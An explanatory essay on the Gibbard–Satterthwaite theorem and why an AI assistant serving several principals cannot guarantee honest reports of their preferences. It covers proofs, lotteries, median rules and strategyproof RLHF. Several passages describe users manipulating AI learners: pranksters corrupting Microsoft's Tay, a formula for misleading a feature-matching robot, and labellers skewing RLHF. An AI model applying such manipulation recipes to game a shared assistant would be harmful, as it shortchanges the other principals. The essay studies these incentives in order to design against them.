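# Can one AI assistant get honest preferences from several principals? The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its escapes

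## The problem of one assistant serving several principals

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in the 1970s. Roughly, if a rule chooses among three or more outcomes and accepts any preferences people might hold, it either gives one person control or sometimes rewards somebody for lying. The theorem grew out of work on voting, but it is also relevant to AI assistants that serve several people, because such an assistant has to learn what each person wants to act sensibly for the group, and people may have reasons to distort what they tell it.

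Economists call a person on whose behalf an agent acts a *principal*, and AI researchers have adopted the term. With one principal, lying to the assistant is mostly self-defeating. A traveller who prefers window seats but tells her booking assistant that she prefers aisle seats gets an aisle seat. When several principals want different things, the assistant has to compromise, and each principal may get a better result by lying to shift the compromise in their favour.

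### From one principal to several

AI researchers often study the one-person case with a model called the *assistance game*, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. It has two players, a human and a robot, where "robot" means any AI system, with or without a body. The human has a payoff function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The robot receives the same payoff as the human but starts out unsure what the function is, so both do best when the human teaches the robot what she wants. She may still act a little unnaturally. Someone showing a robot around her garden might linger over roses she would normally walk past, to show how much she cares about them. But this gives the robot a more accurate picture of her wishes, which benefits them both.

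*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to a robot that acts for any number of people, each with a private payoff function. A second paper with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) developed it further later that year. The robot pursues some combination of everyone's payoffs, usually the sum, while each human pursues their own, so the game is "no longer fully cooperative".

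The version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse has two stages. First, each person does some work in view of the robot, which treats the work as a *demonstration*, or evidence of what the person values. Then the robot acts on what it has inferred about everyone. Let the robot's whole procedure be *g*, the demonstrations *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and the people's payoffs *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. The designers want the robot's behaviour, *g*(*d*₁, *d*₂, …), to maximise the sum *R*₁ + *R*₂ + …, but the first person picks *d*₁ to maximise *R*₁ alone. (This leaves aside, for now, what the work itself is worth to her.) Nothing in the set-up guarantees that her best choice is the demonstration she would have given with no robot watching.

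Feature matching, a common family of learning methods, illustrates the temptation to misrepresent preferences. These methods tune a robot until its behaviour matches the average of the demonstrations on certain measured features. Suppose three people share a robot gardener, and the feature is the share of time spent on vegetables. Two of them demonstrate 20 and 30 percent, and the third wants the robot to spend 40 percent. If she demonstrates 40, the average is 30. If she demonstrates 70, the average is 40, as she wanted, but the robot has learned something false about her preferences.

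Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay as a real case of users manipulating a shared learner. Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, and it learned to converse from other people's tweets. Within a day, a group of pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its posts. They knew Tay was learning from them and fed it large amounts of extreme material. The case fits the model only loosely, since the pranksters also disagreed with Microsoft about what the bot was for, and it is hard to say whether they overstated their tastes or simply indulged them.

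Shared assistants are now ordinary workplace products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an assistant for the messaging service Slack, with one Claude per channel. Anyone in the channel can delegate tasks to it and, according to Anthropic's help pages, save or correct what it remembers. Business customers can also use ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams channels, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). Consumer versions have fared less well. Microsoft (2025) launched group chats in which its Copilot assistant would propose options and tally votes for up to 32 people, but Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* gives August 2026 as the start of their withdrawal. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives July 2026 as the date for winding down a similar feature.

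The language models in these products are mostly trained on the assumption that they serve one principal. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace this assumption to training data with a single slot for "the user" in each conversation, and to training methods that reduce preferences to one score. When three colleagues write to such a model, the surrounding software typically pastes their messages into that one slot. Yang and colleagues define the several-user task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy, but they fix the weights and utilities in advance for their tests and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. An assistant in an office has to work out the utilities from what people type, how they vote and what it sees them do, and the people with something to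 gain control all of that.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

A small example will serve throughout. Ana, Ben and Chloe share an assistant that has time for one project this month, X, Y or Z. Each project is worth a certain amount to each of them, in dollars:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Ben | 100 | 700 | 200 |
| Chloe | 300 | 150 | 550 |
| Total | 900 | 1,250 | 850 |

The *welfare* of a choice is the sum of the principals' true values for it, so Y is the best project by a wide margin. Y is also best if we compare only the worst-off person under each project, as someone who objects to adding one person's dollars to another's might prefer. The worst-off person gets 150 under Y (Chloe), but only 100 under X (Ben) or Z (Ana).

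The assistant cannot see the table, so it needs a *mechanism*, meaning any fixed procedure that turns what the principals say or do into the assistant's choice. A vote is a mechanism, and so is a learning algorithm that watches people work.

Under plurality voting, the most familiar rule, each person names a project, the project with the most votes wins, and the assistant breaks ties at random. If all three vote honestly, Ana names X, Ben names Y and Chloe names Z, so the projects tie. Ana then has a one-in-three chance of each project, worth (500 + 400 + 100) ÷ 3, or about $333, to her on average. If she votes for Y instead, Y wins by two votes to one and she gets $400 for certain. So she has a reason to claim that Y is her favourite when it isn't. Ben and Chloe have no such reason, because each also expects about $333 from the tie and neither has a second choice worth that much.

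Ana's switch, which many people would call a sensible compromise, raises average welfare from $1,000 under the honest tie to $1,250. But the assistant reached the right answer through a false belief about Ana, and under other mechanisms the same temptation to misreport can hurt the group. Suppose the assistant asks everyone for dollar values and picks the project with the highest reported total. Honest reports lead to Y. If Ana instead reports 1,000 for X and nothing for the others, X wins with 1,400 against 850 for Y and 750 for Z. She gains $100 and the group loses $350. Requiring everyone's numbers to add up to 1,000 would not stop her, since both her true and false numbers already do. Chloe could gain $400 by doing the same for Z.

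Comparing the projects two at a time by majority rule doesn't settle the choice, because every project loses to another. Ana and Chloe prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Chloe prefer Z to X. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. If the assistant holds the votes in sequence, the order determines the result. When X faces Y first and the winner faces Z, honest voting selects X and then Z, which leaves Ana with $100. If she votes for Y in the first round instead, Y beats X and then Z, and she gets $400 again.

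Whether Ana should use her plurality trick depends on how she expects the others to vote. Suppose she is sure that Ben will vote for Y but suspects that Chloe, who likes Y least, might give up on Z and vote for X. If Chloe does, Ana's honest vote makes X win and brings Ana $500. Ana should vote honestly if she thinks the chance of Chloe switching is above 40 percent, and vote for Y if she thinks it is below. Plurality therefore gives Ana no *dominant strategy*, an action that is at least as good for a person as any alternative, whatever everyone else does.

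A mechanism is *strategyproof* if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone. Majority voting between just two projects is strategyproof, because voting for the project you like less can only help it win. Under a strategyproof mechanism, Ana would not need to guess what Chloe will do, and the assistant could take each report at face value. Fickinger and colleagues use an older word, "straightforward", for a mechanism that gives every person a dominant strategy. The word suits demonstrations, because no demonstration is labelled as the honest one.

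### Misreports, mistakes and disagreements

Here, a *misreport* is anything a principal says or does to misrepresent their true preferences and get a better result. It need not be malicious, but it must be deliberate, so honest errors don't count.

People often choose badly without meaning to mislead anyone. In one part of their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues model such people with a standard formula, under which the odds of choosing an option rise exponentially with its value. Suppose each extra $100 multiplies the odds of Ana's choosing a project by about 2.7. If asked many times, she would pick X about 72% of the time, Y 27% and Z 1%. An assistant that knew how careful she was could estimate the gaps between her values from those frequencies, and its estimates would improve as it asked more. Repeated questions don't correct a deliberate misreport. If Ana has decided that Y is her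 best vote, she names Y every time, and each answer makes the assistant more confident in a false conclusion about her values.

Honest error is still harder to deal with in a group. With one noisy person, the assistant does well enough by following her most frequent suggestion. If it does the same with Ana, Ben and Chloe, it gets one suggestion each for X, Y and Z, from which it learns nothing about the totals. But more or better questions can supply the missing information, as long as the answers are sincere.

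Disagreement is also a separate problem, and perfect honesty would not solve it. Ana, Ben and Chloe have three different favourites, so even an assistant that could read the table would have to disappoint two of them. People may argue in good faith over whether it should maximise the total or protect whoever does worst. Disagreement matters here because it gives the principals a motive to misreport their preferences. If all three had Ben's values, all three would want Y and none could gain by pretending otherwise.

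In practice the assistant may not be able to tell which of these it is facing. A vote for Y from Ana looks the same whether she likes Y best, pressed the wrong button, or worked out that X was going to lose. The assistant has no independent record of her values to check the vote against. But its designers can choose the mechanism, which affects her reasons for telling the truth.

Ana, Ben and Chloe may each want anything and say anything about the three projects. Under these conditions, the theorem rules out a strategyproof mechanism for one assistant to learn what they really value, unless a single person decides. The designers then have to ask which of the theorem's conditions they could give up, what the three would lose as a result, and whether real people would then be honest.

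## What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved, and why an assistant that infers is covered

By the early 1960s, scholars of voting suspected that no voting system could guarantee honest votes. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson stated this suspicion in 1961 but proved it only for a class of majority games (Vlek 2009, *Allan Gibbard*). Gibbard confirmed it for every voting system that doesn't use chance (1973, *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*). Satterthwaite proved the same theorem in his doctoral thesis that year, and wrote his 1975 article after reading Gibbard's proof (Eichinger 2009, *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*).

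The theorem concerns rules under which each person ranks the alternatives and the rankings alone determine a single winner. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives the precise statement. Any such rule has at least one of these properties:

- It is *manipulable*: for some combination of rankings, somebody gets a result they prefer by submitting a false one.
- It is *dictatorial*: one person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
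- It has no more than two possible outcomes.

So a strategyproof rule with three or more possible outcomes must have a dictator. Each premise matters, and each is easy to misread.

An outcome counts only if some combination of reports would bring it about. If an assistant has fifty projects on its list but will only do X or Y whatever its principals report, it has two possible outcomes, and it can choose between them by majority vote without giving anyone a reason to lie.

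The theorem also assumes that people may hold any preferences. Economists call the set of allowed preferences the *domain*. With three projects and no ties, each person has six possible rankings, so there are 216 possible combinations for Ana, Ben and Chloe. The rule is manipulable if any of these combinations gives someone a reason to lie.

The 1973 theorem excludes chance, so the same reports must always lead to the same project. Plurality voting with random tie-breaking therefore falls outside the theorem, but making it deterministic doesn't remove the incentive to vote dishonestly. Suppose ties go to the project that comes first in the alphabet. If Ana, Ben and Chloe vote honestly, the projects tie and X wins, which is worth only $100 to Ben. If Ben votes for Z instead, Z wins by two votes to one, he gets $200, and welfare falls from $900 to $850.

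Lastly, honesty has to be a dominant strategy, which means it must serve each person at least as well as lying would, whatever the others report, including reports no sensible person would make. A rule can fail this demanding standard without people often lying. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why someone might not take a chance to gain by lying, and quotes a philosophy handbook's remark that the ignorance and stupidity in question are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee, and how often people find such chances is an empirical question.

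### A proof through menus

The proof is easiest to follow with two people, so we leave Chloe out for now. Suppose that Ana and Ben each rank X, Y and Z without ties, that the assistant's rule is strategyproof, and that all three projects are possible outcomes. Ben's *menu* is the set of projects he can bring about by varying his report while Ana's stays fixed. Economists call this an "option set", and Sen (2001), in *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem*, credits the technique to Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg.

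Suppose Ana's top two projects form a shortlist, which is Ben's menu, and the rule picks whichever of the two he prefers. With the true values from the table, Ana shortlists X and Y, and Ben takes Y. Ben never has a reason to lie. But if his second choice were X instead of Z, Ana could gain by claiming that Z is her second choice. The shortlist would then be X and Z, Ben would take X, and she would get $500 instead of $400. The proof shows that every compromise of this sort lets someone gain by lying in some case.

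The proof first shows that if Ana and Ben both rank a project first, that project wins. Project Y, for example, is a possible outcome, so some pair of reports makes it win. If Ana switches to any report that ranks Y first, Y must still win, because otherwise an Ana who truly liked Y best would gain by going back to her old report. The same reasoning applies when Ben then changes his report, so Y wins whenever both rank it first.

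Ana's favourite is always on the menu, because Ben can get that project by agreeing with her. Ben always gets the item he likes best on the menu, because otherwise he would submit whichever report produced it.

**The menu depends only on Ana's favourite.** Suppose it contained Y when she reported X–Y–Z but not when she reported X–Z–Y. If Ben ranked Y first and X second, reporting X–Y–Z would get her Y, and reporting X–Z–Y would get her X. If her true ranking were X–Y–Z, she would therefore report X–Z–Y to get her favourite, which is the flaw in the shortlist rule.

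**The menu contains either only Ana's favourite or every project.** Suppose her favourite is X and the menu contains Y but not Z. Her lower rankings don't affect the menu, so we can assume her true ranking is X–Z–Y. Suppose Ben ranks Z first and Y second. Z isn't on the menu, so he gets Y. If Ana claims Z is her favourite, she and Ben both rank Z first, so it wins. She prefers Z to Y, so she would lie.

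**Ben's menu is of the same kind whatever Ana's favourite is.** Suppose instead that his menu contains only X when Ana ranks X first, but contains everything when she ranks Y first. Ana's true ranking is Y–X–Z, and Ben likes Z best. If she is honest, Ben picks Z, her last choice. If she claims to like X best, she gets X, which she prefers to Z.

So either Ben's menu only ever contains Ana's favourite, and Ana dictates, or it always contains every project, and Ben dictates. The argument works for any larger number of projects, but it needs a third one to serve as Z, which is why it doesn't apply to majority voting between two projects.

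To add Chloe, Sen reduces three people to two. If Ana and Ben always submit identical rankings, they act as one person, the pair. The rule that the pair and Chloe face is still strategyproof, because any switch by the pair from its true ranking to a false one can be split into two moves, Ana's and then Ben's. Neither move can improve the outcome according to the true ranking, so the whole switch can't either. By the two-person result, either Chloe or the pair dictates.

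Suppose Chloe dictates to the pair and likes X best. Then X wins whenever Ana and Ben submit the same ranking. Now suppose Y wins when they submit two different rankings. Ana could make X win by copying Ben's ranking, so if she has no reason to do that, her ranking must place Y above X. If Ben's true preferences matched Ana's ranking, submitting it would make X win, but submitting his original ranking would make Y win, which he would prefer. That would make the rule manipulable, so Y can't win, and Chloe dictates in every case.

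Suppose instead that the pair dictates. If we hold Chloe's report fixed, Ana and Ben face a two-person rule. They can bring about any project by agreeing on it, so one of them dictates. But Chloe's report might still decide which one. Suppose Ana dictates when Chloe reports a ranking with X above Y, and Ben dictates when she reports one with Y above X. Let Ana's favourite be Y and Ben's be X. If Chloe prefers X, she gets Y by being honest and X by lying. So the dictator can't depend on her report. The same step extends the result to four or more people, and Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, works through it for any number.

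*A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a different proof, which makes it easier to see how power ends up with one person. A group is *decisive* if the rule always selects a project that all its members rank first. Everybody together is decisive, by the fact about agreement. Ninjbat shows that any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating the step leaves one decisive person. Gibbard's original proof was less direct. It built a group ranking from the voting rule and then applied Kenneth Arrow's older impossibility theorem about group rankings.

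Sen points out that his proof doesn't require every ranking to be possible, only that for any two projects, somebody could rank one first and the other second. This also holds for the menu argument above. Forbidding a few odd rankings therefore won't produce an honest rule without a dictator, unless the restriction affects people's top choices.

### Rules that use chance

Choosing the winner by lottery can make lying unprofitable, and Gibbard's 1977 paper shows what such lotteries allow. Each person still submits a ranking, but the rankings now determine each project's probability of winning. A person manipulates the rule if a false ranking gives them a lottery with a higher expected value than their honest ranking would. A strategyproof rule has to prevent this for every set of dollar values that fits the person's honest ranking.

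Under some rules, no one gains by lying. For example, the assistant can draw one ballot at random and follow it, or it can collect everyone's rankings, draw two projects at random, and let the majority decide between them. Under the second rule, a false ranking matters only if it changes which of the two projects wins, and it can only change the winner to the one the liar likes less. In our example, each project wins one of the three possible contests, so each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Average welfare is $1,000, no better than under the tied plurality vote.

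Gibbard proved that no strategyproof rule is much better. He calls a rule *unilateral* if only one person's report can affect the result, and *duple* if only two fixed alternatives can ever win. Every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, with odds that don't depend on anyone's report. In effect, the assistant first picks a person or a pair of projects without looking at the reports. This excludes the more attractive option of using the reports to find several good projects and then drawing lots among them.

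He also considers a mild efficiency requirement, that a project must have no chance of winning if everybody ranks some other project above it. Drawing pairs fails this requirement, because the draw might produce two projects that everyone likes less than the third. He shows that with three or more alternatives, the only strategyproof rules that meet the requirement pick a dictator at random, with fixed odds.

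A stronger requirement removes even those. The rule must never produce a lottery when there is another that everyone would prefer. Suppose one principal values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, a case that Fickinger and colleagues mention in a different context. Tossing a coin to decide whose favourite wins gives each principal 0.3 on average, while the middle option gives each 0.4 for certain, so the coin toss fails the requirement. Gibbard proved that with three or more alternatives, a strategyproof rule meets this requirement only if one fixed person dictates.

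Gibbard's 1977 theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between alternatives, and it isn't quite true without that assumption. If Ana dictates but Ben chooses among her favourites when they tie, nobody has a reason to lie. Yet this rule is not a mixture of the permitted kinds. Gibbard thought this exception did little to weaken the result, because the rule is still such a mixture whenever nobody is indifferent. In this example, Ana would then decide alone.

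### Watching people instead of asking them

All these rules use ballots, but the theorem also applies to an assistant that infers what people want from their messages, their edits to a shared document or the tasks they do first.

Gibbard's main theorem of 1973 applies to an assistant that infers preferences because it concerns *game forms*, not just voting. A game form consists of a set of possible actions for each person and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of actions. If Ana does *s*₁, Ben does *s*₂ and Chloe does *s*₃, the outcome is *g*(*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃). The actions can be anything, including whole plans such as "work on the budget until Chloe objects, then switch to the website", so a game form can describe a month of conversation as well as a single ballot. Voting is the special case in which the actions are rankings.

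Gibbard asked whether each person in a game form has a dominant strategy for every set of preferences they might hold. If they do, and at least three outcomes are possible, the game form has a dictator, someone who can force any of the outcomes by their own action. This result does not require a definition of an honest action, which a game form does not include.

The proof turns the game form back into a vote. Suppose that everyone does have a dominant strategy for every ranking. Imagine a clerk who collects the three rankings and then performs, on each person's behalf, the action that is dominant for the ranking they submitted. If σ₁(*P*₁) is the action that is dominant for Ana when her ranking is *P*₁, and likewise for the others, the outcome is

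*v*(*P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃) = *g*(σ₁(*P*₁), σ₂(*P*₂), σ₃(*P*₃)).

This new rule *v* is a strategyproof voting rule. If Ana gives the clerk a false ranking, the clerk performs some other action for her, which cannot serve her better than her dominant action. By the theorem about voting, *v* has a dictator, and a further check shows that the same person dictates in *g*. Economists call this way of replacing a complicated procedure with an honest vote the *revelation principle*.

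When an assistant learns by watching, demonstrations count as votes. Ana may well have a demonstration that shows her tastes accurately. But unless one person dictates the outcome or only two outcomes are possible, someone's best demonstration will, in some circumstances, depend on what the others do.

Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended this result to game forms that involve chance. If the numbers of people, actions and alternatives are finite and everyone always has a dominant strategy, the game form again works as a mixture of unilateral and duple ones.

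### An assistant that sees through lies

A more capable assistant might anticipate exaggeration and correct for it. Suppose it asks for dollar values that add up to 1,000, and has noticed that people with tastes like Ana's put all 1,000 on their favourite. When Ana reports 1,000 for X, the assistant reads this as 500 for X, 400 for Y and 100 for Z. It decodes Ben's and Chloe's reports the same way, recovers the true table and does Y.

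This works while Ana believes the assistant takes her at her word. Once she understands the decoding, she will look for a report that decodes to something more useful to her. If some report decodes to 1,000 for X, she will send that one. If none does, a person who really cares only about X cannot convey this, and the assistant will misjudge her.

Even if the assistant also models this reaction, then the reaction to that, and so on, the whole procedure still maps what people do to what the assistant does. It is therefore a game form, and the theorem applies to all of it, including the decoder. If the decoder learns over time, each person's action is a plan for the whole period. Making the assistant more intelligent doesn't avoid this, because the proof makes no assumption about how hard the rule is to compute.

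This argument doesn't imply that a decoding assistant would choose badly. If it guesses correctly what everyone believes about everyone else, it may find Y, much as Ana's insincere vote for Y helped the group under plurality. But the designers lose the guarantee, because the result now depends on those guesses.

The assistant might also have evidence that the principals can't influence, such as a record of what Ana did before anyone thought of installing the assistant. But such evidence can avoid the theorem only if it rules out some preferences. As long as all 216 combinations of rankings remain possible, even if most are unlikely, the theorem applies to whatever the assistant does next. Evidence that ruled out many of them would in effect restrict the domain.

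### Learning from demonstrations

The two 2020 papers on multi-principal assistance games apply Gibbard's results to robots that learn from demonstrations. In the earlier one, Fickinger and colleagues give each person a payoff that puts weight α on the value of their own demonstration and weight 1 − α on what the robot later does. They state that when α is small enough, a deterministic mechanism can give everyone a dominant strategy only if one person dictates or the robot has just two possible courses of action, and a mechanism that uses chance can do so only if it is a mixture of unilateral and duple mechanisms. The condition on α matters because Gibbard's theorem assumes that people care only about the outcome. Someone who loses a lot by demonstrating badly may prefer to be honest, and both papers build positive results on this.

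In the later paper, the demonstrations and the robot's response are all paths through a finite set of situations and actions. Because the number of possible paths is finite, the robot's learning procedure is a game form, and the paper applies Gibbard's 1978 theorem to it. The paper concludes that the mechanisms the theorem still allows are not acceptable.

This application is exact when the robot takes a single action, as with one project for one month, but longer tasks need an additional assumption. In the model, a path's payoff is the sum of the payoffs of its steps, which rules out some preferences over paths. For example, if an hour among the roses and an hour among the vegetables each have a fixed value to Ana, she can't prefer a mixed afternoon to both an all-roses afternoon and an all-vegetables one.

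That restriction leaves a small gap. Suppose that the assistant has three months instead of one, that projects can be repeated, and that their values add up. It can let Ana choose the first month's project, Ben the second and Chloe the third. Each of them does best by naming their true favourite, whatever the others say. Nobody dictates the whole schedule, and more than two schedules are possible. But the three get X, Y and Z, worth $3,000 in total, while three months of Y would be worth $3,750. Taking turns has the same average welfare as drawing a ballot at random, and neither method ever picks a compromise that nobody ranks first.

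### How to mislead a feature-matching robot

Fickinger and colleagues also show how a demonstrator can exploit *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, a widely used form of feature matching. The method treats the demonstrator as a slightly careless planner who chooses with the exponential odds described earlier and whose payoff is a weighted sum of the features. The robot looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. At those weights, the robot's expected features equal the demonstrated average.

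With one demonstrator, this is sensible. With several, the robot in these papers pools all the demonstrations as though they came from one person, and this gives each demonstrator a simple recipe. If there are *N* people, and one of them wants the average to equal her own ideal, she should demonstrate

*N* × (her ideal) − (the sum of what the others demonstrate).

Suppose you and one other person each show a robot a value for some feature, and the robot produces the average. You want 0.9, and the other person shows 0.1. If you honestly show 0.9, the robot produces 0.5. To get 0.9, you would have to show 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

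Whether you can do this depends on the feature. If it is a count, such as the number of loads of compost carried per hour, 1.7 may be feasible. If it is a share of working time, you can't go above 1, which would raise the average only from 0.5 to 0.55. Such limits matter more in larger groups. With nine others who each show 0.1, you would need to show 8.1, and going from an honest 0.9 to the maximum of 1 would raise the average only from 0.18 to 0.19. You would still be tempted to exaggerate, but doing so may have little effect on the robot.

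In a real task, the demonstrator has to find a path that comes close to the target, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Fickinger and colleagues show that this does not make manipulation too hard to compute, which is the protection that researchers in social choice have sometimes hoped for. Instead of searching through paths one by one, their program computes how often to take each action in each place at each moment, subject to the constraint that the robot can only leave a place it has reached. Minimising the squared distance to the target is then a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

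The program needs to know what the others have demonstrated. In an office where colleagues can see each other's work, a person might have a fair idea. Someone who has to act first, or who sees little of the others' work, would have to guess, and a bad guess could push the average past her own ideal.

The authors tested their method in a *gridworld*, a simulated grid in which a robot moves from square to square. In the earlier paper, the grid measured five squares by six, each path lasted 40 steps, and the squares differed in three features. The second of the two demonstrators gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0, and her payoff included both her own path and the robot's. The first demonstrator's best path was the honest one when she cared only about the first feature, which the second also liked. When she cared only about the third feature, to which the second was indifferent, the program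 found a misleading path that served her better.

This illustrates what it means to lack a dominant strategy, because the second person's tastes were the same in both cases and only her partner had changed. In the later paper's gridworld, the sum of the two payoffs was also markedly higher when the second person had reason to be honest. But the first person always demonstrated honestly, so the tests show only what one strategic person can gain from an honest partner, not what happens when both try to mislead the robot.

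The same learning methods can do well when disagreement is honest and mild. Fickinger and colleagues cite work by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, who found that feature matching recovers a good policy when the demonstrators' payoffs are random variations on a shared payoff.

### Ways around the theorem

The table below pairs each condition of the theorem with the escape that drops it. Payments relax the unrestricted domain condition, which allows people to rank the outcomes in any order. If the assistant can charge people, an outcome consists of a project and a bill for each person. Everyone presumably prefers a smaller bill for the same project, so some rankings of these outcomes can't occur.

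| Condition of the theorem | Escape that gives it up |
|---|---|
| People may have any preferences over the projects | Use the assistant only where preferences follow a known pattern, such as options on a line |
| People may have any preferences over complete outcomes, including bills | Charge payments, and assume that everyone values money in a known way |
| People care only about what the assistant does, so their own actions cost them nothing | Learn from work whose direct results matter to the people doing it |
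| The same actions always lead to the same outcome | Use a lottery, within the limits that Gibbard found in 1977 and 1978 |
| Everyone has a dominant strategy | Accept that lying will sometimes pay, and try to make it rare or harmless |
| At least three outcomes are possible | Offer only two options and take a majority vote |
| Nobody dictates | Put one principal in charge |

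## The case for restricting which preferences are allowed

The theorem covers every possible ranking of the options, including ones that people are unlikely to hold. Someone whose ideal room temperature is 21 degrees, for example, will not prefer 15 degrees to 19. If an assistant handles only questions like this, and everyone's preferences follow this pattern, some situations in which lying would help never arise. An action that was not a dominant strategy can then become one, as *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* explains. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, called the theorem's assumptions "too demanding" and looked for rules that give no one a reason to lie when fewer preferences are allowed.

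This escape needs no lottery and no payments.

### Options on a line

Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie on a line and each person has a favourite and, on each side of it, likes options less the further away they are. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948. People can disagree completely about which option is best, and they may mind a move in one direction more than in the other. Someone who wants a 30-minute meeting might prefer 60 minutes to 25.

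Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share an assistant that has 100 hours to divide between maintenance and new work. Ana's ideal is 20 hours of maintenance, Ben's is 30 and Chloe's is 70. If the assistant takes the mean of honest reports, it spends 40 hours on maintenance. If Chloe reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 50, which she prefers because it is closer to 70.

Now suppose the assistant takes the median, the middle report. Honest reports give 30 hours, and Chloe's report of 100 still gives 30. She can move the median only by reporting less than 30, which takes it further from her ideal of 70. Ana can only raise it, which she doesn't want, and Ben already has his ideal. Whatever the others report, anyone who is unhappy with the median can only push it further from their ideal. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Black was also the first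 to show this and that the median option beats every other option in a majority vote.

Moulin worked out which other rules have the same property. He considered rules that ask each person only for their favourite. If such a rule is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and never picks an option when everybody prefers some other, it must be a median of the real favourites and some fixed extra votes, one fewer than the number of people. Economists call the extra votes *phantom voters*. The designers choose them in advance, and with three people there are two:

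| Fixed votes | Hours chosen when the ideals are 20, 30 and 70 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 30 | Takes the ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 20 | Takes the lowest ideal |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | Stays at 50 unless all three want less or all three want more |

These rules don't include the mean or any rule that gives more weight to people who care more, and this can increase the group's losses. If each person loses a dollar for every hour between the result and their ideal, the median is the best choice, with a total loss of $50 against $60 for the mean. But if Chloe loses $5 an hour, the median costs the group $210, while giving her 70 hours would cost it only $90. An assistant that uses a median has no way to find this out, because Chloe would have reason to claim that she cares a lot even if she didn't.

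### The three projects

No ordering of X, Y and Z on a line makes Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's preferences all single-peaked. If it did, none of them would rank the middle project last. But Ana ranks Z last, Ben X and Chloe Y, so no project can go in the middle. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) states the general rule that everyone with single-peaked preferences ranks one of the two end options last. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) finds the same obstacle in another set of three cyclic rankings.

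If Chloe ranked the projects Z, Y, X instead, nobody would rank Y last. Everyone's preferences would then fit the order X–Y–Z, with Ana's favourite at one end, Ben's in the middle and Chloe's at the other end. The median of the three favourites would be Y, and nobody could gain by lying alone. If Ana named Y instead of X, Y would still win, and if she named Z, she would get her least favourite project. Choosing the median on a line also prevents groups from gaining by lying together.

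So swapping two adjacent projects in one person's ranking is enough to make an honest rule possible. It also removes the majority cycle, because Y would now beat both X and Z.

### Several questions at once

An assistant usually has several questions to settle, and if they are independent, it can take a separate median for each. Kim Border and James Jordan (1983) and Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti (1993) showed, in slightly different settings, that when preferences are single-peaked on every issue and the issues don't interact, any strategyproof rule that can produce every combination of outcomes must settle each issue by its own median-like rule. Moulin described such rules with phantom voters, while Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti listed the groups large enough to move the result past each point. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings,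 Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects the two descriptions.

Taking the median on each issue separately can reward lying when the issues interact. Suppose the assistant must decide how many hours to spend building a new website and how many to spend on advertising. Ana wants 40 of each, but she thinks advertising the old website would be worse than doing nothing. Ben wants no work on the website and 60 hours of advertising, and Chloe wants neither. If everyone is honest, the medians are 0 and 40, so the assistant advertises the old website. If Ana claims to want no advertising, both medians are 0, which she prefers.

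Border and Jordan found that interactions of this kind leave only dictatorial rules, even if everyone's satisfaction follows a simple quadratic formula. Lin Zhou (1991) reached a similar conclusion for a broader class of preferences, assuming only that they are continuous and that people like a blend of two options at least as much as the worse one. If all such preferences are allowed and the rule's possible outcomes span two or more dimensions, a strategyproof rule must have a dictator.

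Separate medians also need every combination of settings to be feasible. In geometric terms, the feasible set must be a box, and a fixed budget is not a box. Suppose the assistant has to divide 100 hours among three projects, and the ideal divisions are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Ben | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Chloe | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The medians add up to only 80. If the assistant scales them up to 100, it spends 37.5 hours on X, 37.5 on Y and 25 on Z. Ana can do better by reporting 60, 20 and 20. The medians become 30, 20 and 20, which scale up to about 43, 29 and 29. Her total distance from her ideal falls from 25 hours to about 17.

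### Medians for training AI systems

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used way of training language models. People called labellers compare pairs of responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the paper, *k* labellers each make *n* comparisons. Every response has *d* features, and its value to a labeller is a weighted sum of them. Her choices follow the exponential formula described earlier, so they gradually reveal her weights. To mislead the system, she chooses as though her weights were different.

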